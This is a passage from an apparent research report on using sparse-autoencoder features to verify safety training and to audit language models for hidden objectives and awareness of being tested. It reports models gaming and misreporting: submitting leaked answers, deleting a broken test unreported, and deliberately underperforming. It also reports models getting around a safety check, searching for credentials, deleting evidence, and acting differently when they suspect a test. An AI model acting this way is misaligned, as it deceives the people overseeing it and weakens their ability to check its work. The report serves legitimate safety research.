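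The latent with the highest score shows why they needed both steps. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its score was 0.59, so it was almost four times as active, or more, on the preferred answers as on the rejected ones. This may be because it responds to answers that name a harm in order to object to it. Someone who read only GPT-4o's description would probably have counted the latent as a sign of an unsafe answer.

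To test the 32 latents, Shi and colleagues ranked the training pairs by how strongly the latents favoured the preferred answer, reversed the preference in the top 5%, and trained a new reward model on the altered data. If the latents had nothing to do with safety, reversing these pairs should have done about as much damage as reversing random ones. The results for the larger model, on a standard benchmark for reward models, were as follows.

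| Pairs reversed | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random 5% | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% selected by the reward model's own scores | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5% selected by the safety latents | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The last row is impressive because the damage was confined to safety. Pairs chosen using the reward model's own scores were also influential, but reversing them ruined the model's judgement of ordinary conversation as well. Reversing just 0.5% of pairs (about 500), chosen using the safety latents, lowered the safety score to 86.9.

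Using the latents to improve the data had a smaller effect. When Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of pairs that the latents ranked lowest, the safety score rose by 1.6 points in the larger model and 1.9 in the smaller one. There was little room for improvement, and the larger model's gain was nearly a third of it. Removing more pairs did not help, possibly because doing so also discarded rare borderline cases.

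These experiments show that the latents can find the examples from which a reward model learns about safety. Nobody suppressed the latents to see whether the reward model's scores changed, so the experiments don't show whether the model uses them when it scores an answer. A simple text classifier for refusals might also find many of the same pairs, but Shi and colleagues did not compare their method with one.

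The SAE's training data also made a large difference. Shi and colleagues had trained the SAE first on ordinary web text and then on the safety data. When they skipped the second stage, reversing 0.5% of pairs lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 91.1, whereas with both stages it fell to 83.1. A developer who knows which change to look for can train an SAE on suitable text.

But a sound reward model does not guarantee that the language model learned what the reward model rewards. The language model may produce answers that score highly for bad reasons, so developers would have to examine the language model as well.

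### Toxicity bypassed but not removed

In an early study of preference training, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic, then examined the model's internals to see what had changed. The model was already old and small, but it was convenient for tracing these changes.

Lee and colleagues studied layers in which each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running total, in proportion to how active the neuron is. They found that some of these lists push the model towards toxic words. After preference training, the model wrote less toxic text, but the lists had hardly changed. The training had instead shifted the activations slightly, so that the neurons that promote toxic words were less active. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) summarises this interpretation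 as the model avoiding "toxicity vectors" while generating text. Lee and colleagues also made the model toxic again, which confirmed that it had kept the ability to write toxic text.

Suppose a developer had used a feature dictionary to compare the model before and after training. Latents for toxic language would have become less active on the test prompts whether or not the training had erased the toxic components, so the comparison could not have shown whether they were erased. To find out, the developer would have needed to examine the parameters or intervene on the model.

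Whether the training succeeded depends on what the developer wanted. If the aim was to make toxic replies rarer in ordinary use, bypassing the toxic components may be enough, and the internal evidence explains why the replies changed. But the same evidence shows that the training failed if the developer wanted a model that cannot easily return to toxic language. Further fine-tuning may undo a small shift in activations, and users can do that fine-tuning themselves if the model is downloadable.

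### When several latents can produce a refusal

Refusal is a good subject for a feature check because many safety-trained models refuse dangerous requests and researchers know roughly which latents to look for. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found latents that causally mediate refusal in two open chat models. They tested the latents by intervening on them and measuring the effect on several sets of harmful prompts. Refusal latents also helped linear probes recognise adversarial prompts that differed from those in the probes' training data, which is useful for monitoring.

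Backup latents can complicate this check. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), a paper for the AAAI-26 conference, reports evidence of redundant refusal latents, which stay inactive unless researchers suppress others that act earlier. Similarly, the sleeper agent discussed above kept producing hate messages until Bricken and colleagues suppressed at least ten similar latents together.

Redundancy can make a check of a single latent misleading in several ways. Suppose a model refuses whenever latent A or latent B is active, and B becomes active only when A is not.

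| What happens | What a check on A shows | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers suppress A | Refusals continue, so A seems irrelevant | A normally causes the refusals |
| Later training weakens A | Refusal seems to be failing | B now causes the refusals |
| Later training destroys B | No change | The model has lost its backup |

In the last row, B is inactive on ordinary test prompts both before and after the damage, so even a comparison of every latent in the dictionary would miss the loss. Researchers can find B only by suppressing A and seeing what becomes active in its place. They would then have to suppress A and B together, and keep going until they found no more backups. The number of combinations they need to test depends on the model, and a search that stops after finding two latents may have missed a third.

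However, redundancy probably varies between behaviours. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions, all correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user intended harm, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. A single refusal feature was responsible for most of this drop.

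A developer could not tell from the answers alone whether the model was withholding correct answers or had become confused. Goel and colleagues found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to keep the model from attending to the correct answer. Steering against the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. The model could still produce the correct answers, so its low score did not reflect missing knowledge.

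Watching one latent might work fairly well for this behaviour. But a developer would have to test this to know, and the test covered only short questions with two answers. A backup has many more opportunities to take over when a model writes a long refusal.

### Real change or a dictionary that no longer fits

Many of these checks compare latents before and after training, so the dictionary has to describe both versions of the model equally well. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the study of Gemma 3 1B introduced earlier, shows that this can be hard to judge. For each of four tasks, it compared the original and fine-tuned models on up to 100 test examples, measuring the cosine similarity between their activations and between the latents that a fixed SAE computed from those activations. These are the final values at layer 22, near the end of the model's 26 layers.

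| Fine-tuning task | Similarity of raw activations | Similarity of SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The study concludes that fine-tuning caused a large change in meaning that the raw activations concealed. That could be right. Suppose an activation is (10, 2, 0), where the 10 is the same on every token and the other two numbers are the amounts of two features. After fine-tuning, it is (10, 0, 2). The cosine similarity of the raw activations is 100/104, or 0.96, even though the second feature has replaced the first. An SAE that subtracts the constant part would give latents of (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose similarity is zero.

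But the latents can look completely different after a tiny change. The SAEs in this study use JumpReLU, so a latent is zero until it exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the amounts of two features go from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05). The similarity between the amounts before and after is 0.995, and the model might well behave exactly as before. The latents, however, go from (1.05, 0) to (0, 1.05), so their similarity is again zero.

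A third possibility is that the fine-tuned model uses directions that the dictionary lacks. Researchers could check this by comparing reconstruction error before and after fine-tuning. If the error rises, the dictionary fits the new model less well, but if it stays the same, the change in latents is more likely to be real, although the threshold effect could still exaggerate it. The study does not report the error for the fine-tuned models, so we can't tell from its results which explanation is right.

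The paper also identified the main directions in which training had moved the activations, pushed the original activations along them, and recorded which latents switched on or off most often. Only two of the 40 latents listed for refusal training had labels related to safety, compared with two of the 20 listed for training on logical inference. Safety training therefore did not stand out in the labels, although the original model had already received some safety training and may not have needed many new safety features.

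The study nevertheless argues that safety training is unusual because it affects early layers most, citing 30 listed latents at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method lists ten latents for each unusual direction of movement, so this ratio is based on only four directions, three at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the study's other measure, safety training changed layer 22 much more, since the latents' similarity was 0.707 there and 0.898 at layer 7.

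Some of the apparent side effects may also come from the SAE. With about 16,000 latents, four of the ten listed at layer 22 after safety training had labels unrelated to any function of an assistant, compared with only one when an SAE of about 262,000 latents was applied to the same fine-tuned model. Verifying that the training worked would also require a measure of behaviour, such as how often the model refused before and after training, which the study does not report. Without one, a developer could mistake a large change in the latents for successful training.

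### A feature comparison offered as proof

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do measure behaviour in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, and they infer more from the features. They fine-tuned models that process images and text on 700 generated images of threatening scenes, with 4,200 neutral questions and answers about what the images show. The training data contained no refusals or safety labels. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B complied with an average of 16% of harmful requests across three benchmarks, down from 42%.

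Yang and colleagues propose that exposure to threatening images gave the model a vigilant character. To test this, they used prompts from one of the benchmarks to compare the model's latents before and after training, and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most. Steering with eight of these could make the model more or less safe. The strongest was latent 12, which they call the safety-oriented persona. Adding it to the original model reduced successful attacks by 18%, and removing it from the fine-tuned model increased them by 14%. They write that this "proves that VSFA [their method] works by internalizing safety-oriented persona features".

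The steering results are good evidence that latent 12 can make a model safer. Several steps separate that from the conclusion about training.

They compared the latents by averaging each one's activity over the tokens of the assistant's reply. Each model probably wrote its own reply, so latent 12's activity may have risen only because the fine-tuned model's replies contained more warnings and refusals. The refusal latent in the earlier test case had the same problem.

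The label may also be wrong. Yang and colleagues based their interpretation of the latent partly on the words closest to its direction, which include "warning", "caution", "harmful" and "refuse". A latent that only helps the model write refusals would have the same closest words. Adding such a latent to almost any model might reduce successful attacks, even if that model had never seen a threatening image. Yang and colleagues report no comparison with random latents from the same list of 1,000, a control that Vetter and colleagues used in their work on emergent misalignment.

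The latent also does not account for all of the improvement. On the benchmark that supplied the prompts, the rate of successful attacks fell from 42% to 16%. If the steering figures are percentage points on that benchmark, removing latent 12 reversed 14 of those 26 points. It may also have removed more of the latent's activity than training added, because subtracting a latent's direction can push its activity below its level before fine-tuning. Returning the activity exactly to that level would show how much the rise contributed.

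The main gap, however, is the lack of a comparison model. To attribute the effect to threatening images, Yang and colleagues would need to fine-tune the same model on peaceful images with the same kind of questions and answers. If latent 12 rose just as much in that model, threat could not be the reason. They did vary the visual style of the images and the language model that wrote the training material. Material written by GPT-4o-mini gave much better results than material from three stronger models, and they suggest that its concise answers may have taught the fine-tuned model to give short refusals. This would explain at least part of the improvement more simply than a vigilant character would, and the feature comparison does not rule it out.

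The behavioural results still show a large improvement after training, and the vigilant character may exist. The developers, however, claimed both that the model became safer and that it did so for a particular reason. The benchmarks support the first claim. The feature check had to establish the second, but a model that had merely learned to write short refusals could have passed it.

### Knowledge that training was supposed to remove

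After unlearning, developers need to confirm that the knowledge is gone. A model that refuses to answer a question about cyberattacks, or answers it wrongly, may still know the answer. As noted earlier, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge. They examined publicly available models that other researchers had put through unlearning.

The usual test is a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with four options each. Some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But picking a letter is only one way to express knowledge, and Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of each answer. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the research, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first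 for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

This part of the evidence came from a better use of the models' outputs and did not require looking at their internals. Developers should probably try such tests before anything more elaborate. Examining the internals added an explanation of how a model could fail the usual test while keeping the knowledge.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in an unlearned model with the same neuron in the original and found two broad patterns. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger, setting off activity that disrupted the rest of the computation. In others, the model seemed to reach the correct answer partway through its layers and then suppress it near the output. Interventions inside several of the models supported the conclusion that the knowledge was still there. Shone and Dunlap do not suggest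 that the models were deliberately pretending, since training can produce either pattern without that intention.

The methods that did best on the usual test seem to have relied on the backdoor-like pattern. If disrupting the computation lowers a model's score more reliably than removing the knowledge does, developers who keep the lowest-scoring model will tend to choose one in which the knowledge is hidden rather than removed.

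Hiding knowledge can still be worthwhile. If people can use a model only through a company's website, a barrier that usually stops dangerous answers reduces the risk. The barrier offers much less protection when anyone can download the model and change its parameters. As with the toxicity study, a developer has to specify whether the training should block an output or remove an ability before anyone can check whether it worked.

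Shone and Dunlap used neurons instead of a feature dictionary. Both versions of the model have the same neurons, so this avoids the question of whether a dictionary still fits after training. A dictionary might also have been misleading here, because if a model's computation breaks down whenever it processes text about cybersecurity, the latents for the relevant facts could be inactive, just as they would be if the model had lost those facts.

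The internal evidence is also much better at refuting removal than at confirming it. Finding the correct answer inside a model shows that unlearning did not remove it, but if the method doesn't find the answer, the knowledge may be gone or may be in a form the method cannot read. This ambiguity applies to the nine models that did not rank most of the correct answers first. Researchers could test how far to trust a negative result by running the same check on a model that never saw the hazardous material in training, and on models in which they had deliberately hidden the knowledge in new ways.

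## Audits of models with hidden or unknown problems

Auditors usually don't know what problem they are looking for, unlike developers checking whether a model refuses for the right reason or has lost some piece of knowledge. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere ran an exercise in which the auditors did not know what was wrong with the model.

### A blind auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the reward models that RLHF uses, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited the few they had left out, which suggests that it had picked up a general goal of doing whatever reward models favour. Further training taught it not to reveal this goal when asked.

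Four teams that knew nothing about the goal or the training had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and activations and search its training data. All three found the hidden goal, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

The successful teams used SAEs, prompts designed to trick the model into revealing its hidden problem, and searches of the training data. SAE latents active on text about reward models and their biases led auditors to the training documents that described them. After reading a few of these documents, an auditor could understand the odd recipes.

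But the training documents stated the biases in plain English, so an auditor could have found them without an SAE by searching the data for text about reward models. The game therefore shows that an SAE can help an auditor who doesn't know the answer, but not that the auditor needed one. It also can't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the team that failed lacked the training data too. Adding a fifth team with the data but no internals, and a sixth with the internals but no data, would have separated the two effects.

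Samuel Marks and colleagues later compared eight auditing techniques on the same model, this time knowing its goal. The comparison shows which techniques can uncover relevant evidence, but evidence is easier to recognise when the auditor already knows the answer. Real training data will also rarely contain a written description of the flaw. For example, a model might learn to flatter people from thousands of slightly flattering answers, none of which mentions flattery.

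### Tests that a model recognises

Nobody knows beforehand what problems a released model has. Developers publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model, and much of its evidence about alignment comes from artificial scenarios. In one kind, called a honeypot, the model gets a tempting chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. Good behavior in a honeypot is weaker evidence of alignment if the model can tell that it is being tested.

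The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, but even a suspicion can distort the results.

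Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tempting situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test scenarios, it will misbehave in 0.04 × 5% of them, or 2 in every 1,000. In real use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate could be close to 50 in 1,000. Running more of the same tests would give the developer a more precise estimate of the lower rate but wouldn't reveal the higher one.

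Reading a model's replies to find out whether it knows it is being tested helps only if the model says so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card in which Anthropic declines to report full results for scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that it recognised the scenarios. Because they were all variations on three basic stories, Anthropic expected that it had recognised others without saying so.

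Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, however. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, an outside assessor. The model named Apollo in its written reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", yet still acted covertly and deliberately underperformed so that Meta would deploy it. An auditor therefore has to measure whether recognising a test makes each model's behaviour better or worse, and by how much.

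### What grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from 2025, reports an attempt to audit the model with a feature dictionary. The company had noticed that as post-training (everything after pretraining) went on, the model's outputs referred more and more often to being tested. Its behaviour in the tests improved over the same period, so it was unclear how much of the improvement was real.

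Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint from partway through post-training, then used it to compare an early checkpoint with the final model. The reconstruction error and the number of active latents stayed stable across checkpoints, which makes it less likely that the SAE stopped fitting as the model changed. The Gemma fine-tuning study in the previous section lacked this check.

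For each set of test scenarios, Anthropic ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen. Four latents that seemed related to artificial situations appeared in the top ten. A dash means the latent was not in the top ten for that set.

| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
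| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The honeypot column is the most informative because Anthropic measured activity there only on the prompts, so the rise can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested. The measurements in the other columns included the model's replies, so the rise there might come from such remarks. The latents hardly changed on ordinary web documents, which suggests that post-training had not simply made the model more suspicious of all text.

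None of the four labels mentions a test, though. People at Anthropic wrote these labels by hand to replace the automatic ones, and inferred that a model that represents a scenario as fake or fictional may be treating it as a test. The same top-ten lists include latents for punctuation in data files, C# code and sexual role play. Someone who had not already seen "this appears to be a test" in the model's replies might have passed over the important latents. This search for an unknown problem was easier than it looks because the replies had already suggested the hypothesis.

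Some of the other changes were encouraging. A latent for harmful, mystical-sounding AI characters became less active in the honeypots, as did one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. On questions that invite flattery, latents for factual explanation became more active, and the model flattered people less in separate behavioural tests. These are correlations, but they fit a real change in behaviour. Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but warned that its experiments were "far from airtight".

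It made another comparison without a dictionary. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. If z is the final model's list of logits and z₀ an earlier model's, one can exaggerate the difference between them:

z′ = z + α(z − z₀)

With α at 0, the output matches the final model's. With α at 1, it moves as far beyond the final model as the final model had moved from the earlier one. The exaggerated Sonnet 4.5 said more often, and earlier in its replies, that a scenario was a test. It was also blunter, probably because training against flattery had already made the final model blunter. The method found the same main change as the SAE, and anyone can read its results, but it does not identify a direction in the activations to suppress.

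### Suppressing the suspicion

To learn whether the representations affected behaviour, Anthropic steered against 14 directions that might represent suspicion. Four came from the latents in the table, and six came from other latents for subjects such as fantasy and living in a simulation. The other four did not require a dictionary because they came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

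| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, with suppression | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In one honeypot test, the model had a chance to delete files showing its own misconduct while there was a gap in record-keeping. Normally it refused emphatically. When Anthropic suppressed a direction that distinguished being tested from having a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal reply had not mentioned a test, so an unstated suspicion that it was being tested may have contributed to the refusal.

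A strong push in any direction might have damaged the model enough to cause such behaviour, so Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength, which produced no misaligned actions on the 100 honeypots. This makes the honeypot result fairly convincing. The sabotage result is much weaker, since one bad response out of 50 is already 2%. The highest figure in the honeypot row comes from the most effective of many directions, at strengths that Anthropic adjusted by hand to make the effects visible, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

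The effect could still have other explanations. A direction might combine suspicion with some representation of ethics, so removing it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the prompt pairs did not mention good or bad behaviour and the latents did not appear to encode ethics. The steering may also have made the model less careful in general, since in the example with the deleted files it skipped the reasoning it usually writes before misbehaving.

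The results were similar in longer conversations, where another AI system played the user and simulated the surroundings. Suppressing the latent for fake content increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than steering random latents did. In one conversation, the model ran a mine whose waste was poisoning villages downstream. Unsteered, it called the situation a test and refused to take part. With the latent suppressed, it kept maximising production and described the poisoning as a manageable trade-off. Most of the bad behaviour was similarly compliant, and Anthropic saw little sign of the model pursuing aims of its own.

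Anthropic concluded that suspicion explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. Even in the worst case, the steered model behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 did without steering. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same steering and sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4, so later training seems to have improved behaviour in ways that didn't depend on suspicion. This test is more informative about safety training than a list of changed latents, because it roughly separates the part of an apparent improvement that remains without suspicion from the part that may not.

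The latents were much less useful for predicting individual responses. Anthropic took ten responses from the early copy to each of the 100 honeypots and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The activity of the four latents distinguished good responses from bad ones only slightly better than chance. The latents had some influence on what the model did, but most of the variation in its responses had other causes.

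It is also unclear how much the SAE added. Directions from simple prompt pairs worked too, and in the long conversations one of them was among the two most effective. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued from this case that simple steering had beaten more complex methods. One advantage of the SAE was that it produced the "fake or suspicious content" direction from a comparison of two copies of the model, whereas someone has to think of a concept before writing a prompt pair for it.

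*Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that a model with a hidden plan would do best to misbehave very rarely, when it was confident of success. A hundred honeypots would probably not catch it, with or without steering. Suppression can remove a reason for behaving well, but it can't create the opportunity the model is waiting for.

### From suspicion to incidents in Claude Mythos Preview

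By April 2026, when the system card for Claude Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic was using SAE latents mainly for what this report calls monitoring, applied to the model's behavior in training instead of a set of test prompts. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card, an automated system flagged training transcripts in which a chosen latent was in the top 1% of its activity, and investigators then read them. In one, the model emptied files because it had no tool to delete them, while a latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active.

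The latents could help distinguish an accident from deliberate misconduct. In one episode, an early version of the model was told not to read database records containing the answer to its task, but its search was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, so the mistake was probably genuine. Once the answer was visible, latents for cheating and privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked number and widened its margin of error to make the result look less suspicious.

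In other episodes the latents were easier to misread. In one, an automated safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script, so the model left a gap for the user to add the permission later. Latents for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. A second tool, which translates activations into sentences, indicated that the model represented the workaround as legitimate. The latents correctly reflected that the model was getting around a check, but interpreting "secrecy" as guilty intent would have gone beyond the evidence.

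Steering showed that a latent's activity can be a poor guide to what the model will do. In another transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a latent for unsafe code was active. Suppressing the latent made the model complete the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the search, because the model refused the task as unsafe. In some other cases, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely and strong amplification prevented it. Anthropic attributes this to such latents representing both the forbidden act and its wrongness. If safety training made one of these latents more active, the developer couldn't tell from that alone whether the model had become more dangerous or more cautious.

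Anthropic tried to explain how post-training had changed a model's behaviour. It had the pretrained and final models continue transcripts that ended just before a bad action. The final model cheated on tasks and exceeded the user's wishes more often, but deceived and took destructive actions slightly less often. Anthropic struggled to trace these changes to particular latents. A latent's effect often changed during training, and the latents whose activity shifted most were not clearly the ones with the largest effects. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, because it turned up examples where very similar behaviour was rewarded.

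This is evidence that comparing latents before and after training can fail to explain a change already visible in behaviour, even when a leading developer has full access to its own model. Unlike the sleeper agents, which each had one planted fault, Mythos Preview had been through broad, realistic training.

The SAEs also missed possible reasoning about a grader. The model was told to fix failing tests without modifying test files, but it deleted a test that its own changes had broken and did not mention this in its report. The sentence-writing tool's output for roughly 10% of the tokens suggested that the model was reasoning about how a grader would judge it. Anthropic found SAE latents for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and it suspects that its dictionaries were too small to have learned one. It did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model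 did.

Anthropic had largely stopped using latents to detect evaluation awareness. Using the sentence-writing tool instead, it found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were unclear. In transcripts of real use inside the company, it found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns. This difference is some evidence that the tool was not flagging awareness regardless of context, although the audits also involved higher stakes than ordinary programming, which could explain part of the difference.

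The suppressed directions now came entirely from pairs of prompts. Suppressing them made an early version of the model moderately more willing to help people do harm. It had small effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and the steered model still behaved better than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

### The cards up to Claude Mythos 5.2

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Two months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

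In November, Anthropic used an automated process for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a definite choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

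The 43% isn't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted single turns, because a transcript with many turns gives a model more chances to show awareness. It also isn't comparable with UK AISI's 96%, which counted cases where the model considered the possibility.

cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour, in size or even in direction. The score does not fill that gap, because a judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is not an experiment. The model might have chosen the same thing without it. The suppression tests on Sonnet 4.5 addressed exactly this question, and by cheema's account the newer card leaves it open for a model that recognises tests more often. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewing the same card, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is low.

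Anthropic still examines the internals of its models before release, but it is less certain that the company still uses feature dictionaries. The Mythos Preview card documents their use. cheema's account of the Mythos 5.2 process refers only to interpretability tools, which may or may not include SAEs.

### Other developers and outside assessors

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable feature audit of a model before its release. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment used latents extensively, but on models that its researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) says that developers could monitor a model's actions or activations, but that the company has so far also relied on the model's written reasoning. It also predicts that this reasoning will become harder to monitor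 as models improve.

Outside assessors have published even less on the internals of released models, partly because they seldom get access to them. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 through the same kind of interface that customers use, with the model's reasoning visible. It also received benchmark scores and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a staff member. It had similar access for its November 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.2. This may be adequate for assessing how well the models could do AI research, which was METR's aim, but for an alignment audit it would be close to what the losing team had in the auditing game.

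UK AISI's published work on oversight also focuses on what a model does and writes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring in which one language model reviews another's actions, reasoning or both. They find that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need access to a model's internals, including the ability to steer it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Apollo would benefit from that access, but its own results support the argument. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. An evaluator who can only send prompts can try to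 make the scenarios more realistic, but cannot directly suppress the model's suspicion to see what behaviour that suspicion was preventing.

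## What a dictionary leaves out and how far its labels can be trusted

In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found no latent for awareness of a grader, although evidence from another tool suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader. This casts doubt on the second premise, that the feature dictionary contains the trace of what training changed. Anthropic also found that a latent for secrecy was active while the model seemed to regard its workaround as legitimate, which casts doubt on the third premise, that labels are right and latents drive the behaviour. Researchers have tested both premises, partly in artificial settings where they know the right answer.

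### Concepts too rare to get a latent

Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, even though Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough and name many individual streets.

Whether a concept had a latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. Common chemical elements almost always had one, while rare elements did not. As a rough rule, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent if it appeared about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of working latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working latents to have that chance. The dictionary of 34 million latents had about 12 million working ones, because about 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues expect that finding every feature in every layer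 would take much more computation than training Sonnet did.

This is a problem for safety checks because many of the behaviours developers worry about are rare in ordinary text. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to write weaker code whenever a prompt names a certain company. The SAE's training text may contain no examples of this.

A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City. But this is little help to someone reading a list of labels. The company-specific sabotage might appear as latents for business names, code and password checks, none of which would look alarming.

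### Reconstruction error, splitting and absorption

Reconstruction error is the part of an activation that the latents fail to rebuild, and even a small error can contain something important. Suppose an activation contains 10 units of a chemistry feature and, at right angles to it, 1 unit of a feature for a user who wants to hurt someone. A dictionary with only the chemistry latent captures 100 of the 101 units of squared length, or about 99%, but misses the second feature entirely. If refusal depends on that feature, the dictionary leaves out the information that determines whether the model refuses.

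Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many features an SAE can miss while reconstructing activations well. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real models. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, the top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

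The test may be harder than real use in one respect, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions are more crowded than the 80 to 320 active latents that the same researchers allowed in a real model with 2,304 dimensions. It may be easier in another respect, because the artificial features, unlike real ones, occurred independently of one another.

Even a feature that the dictionary captures may be split across several latents. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Similarly, a small dictionary might have one latent for refusing dangerous requests, while a larger one has separate latents for refusals about weapons, drugs and malware. If training raises the weapons and drugs latents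 by 1 each and lowers the malware latent by 1, then with equal numbers of each request, the single refusal latent in the small dictionary rises by an average of a third of a unit, which hides the new weakness on malware. The fall is visible in the larger dictionary, but someone has to notice it among millions of latents.

Feature absorption is harder to spot because the general latent stays in the dictionary and seems to work. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites the example of a latent for words starting with L that may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

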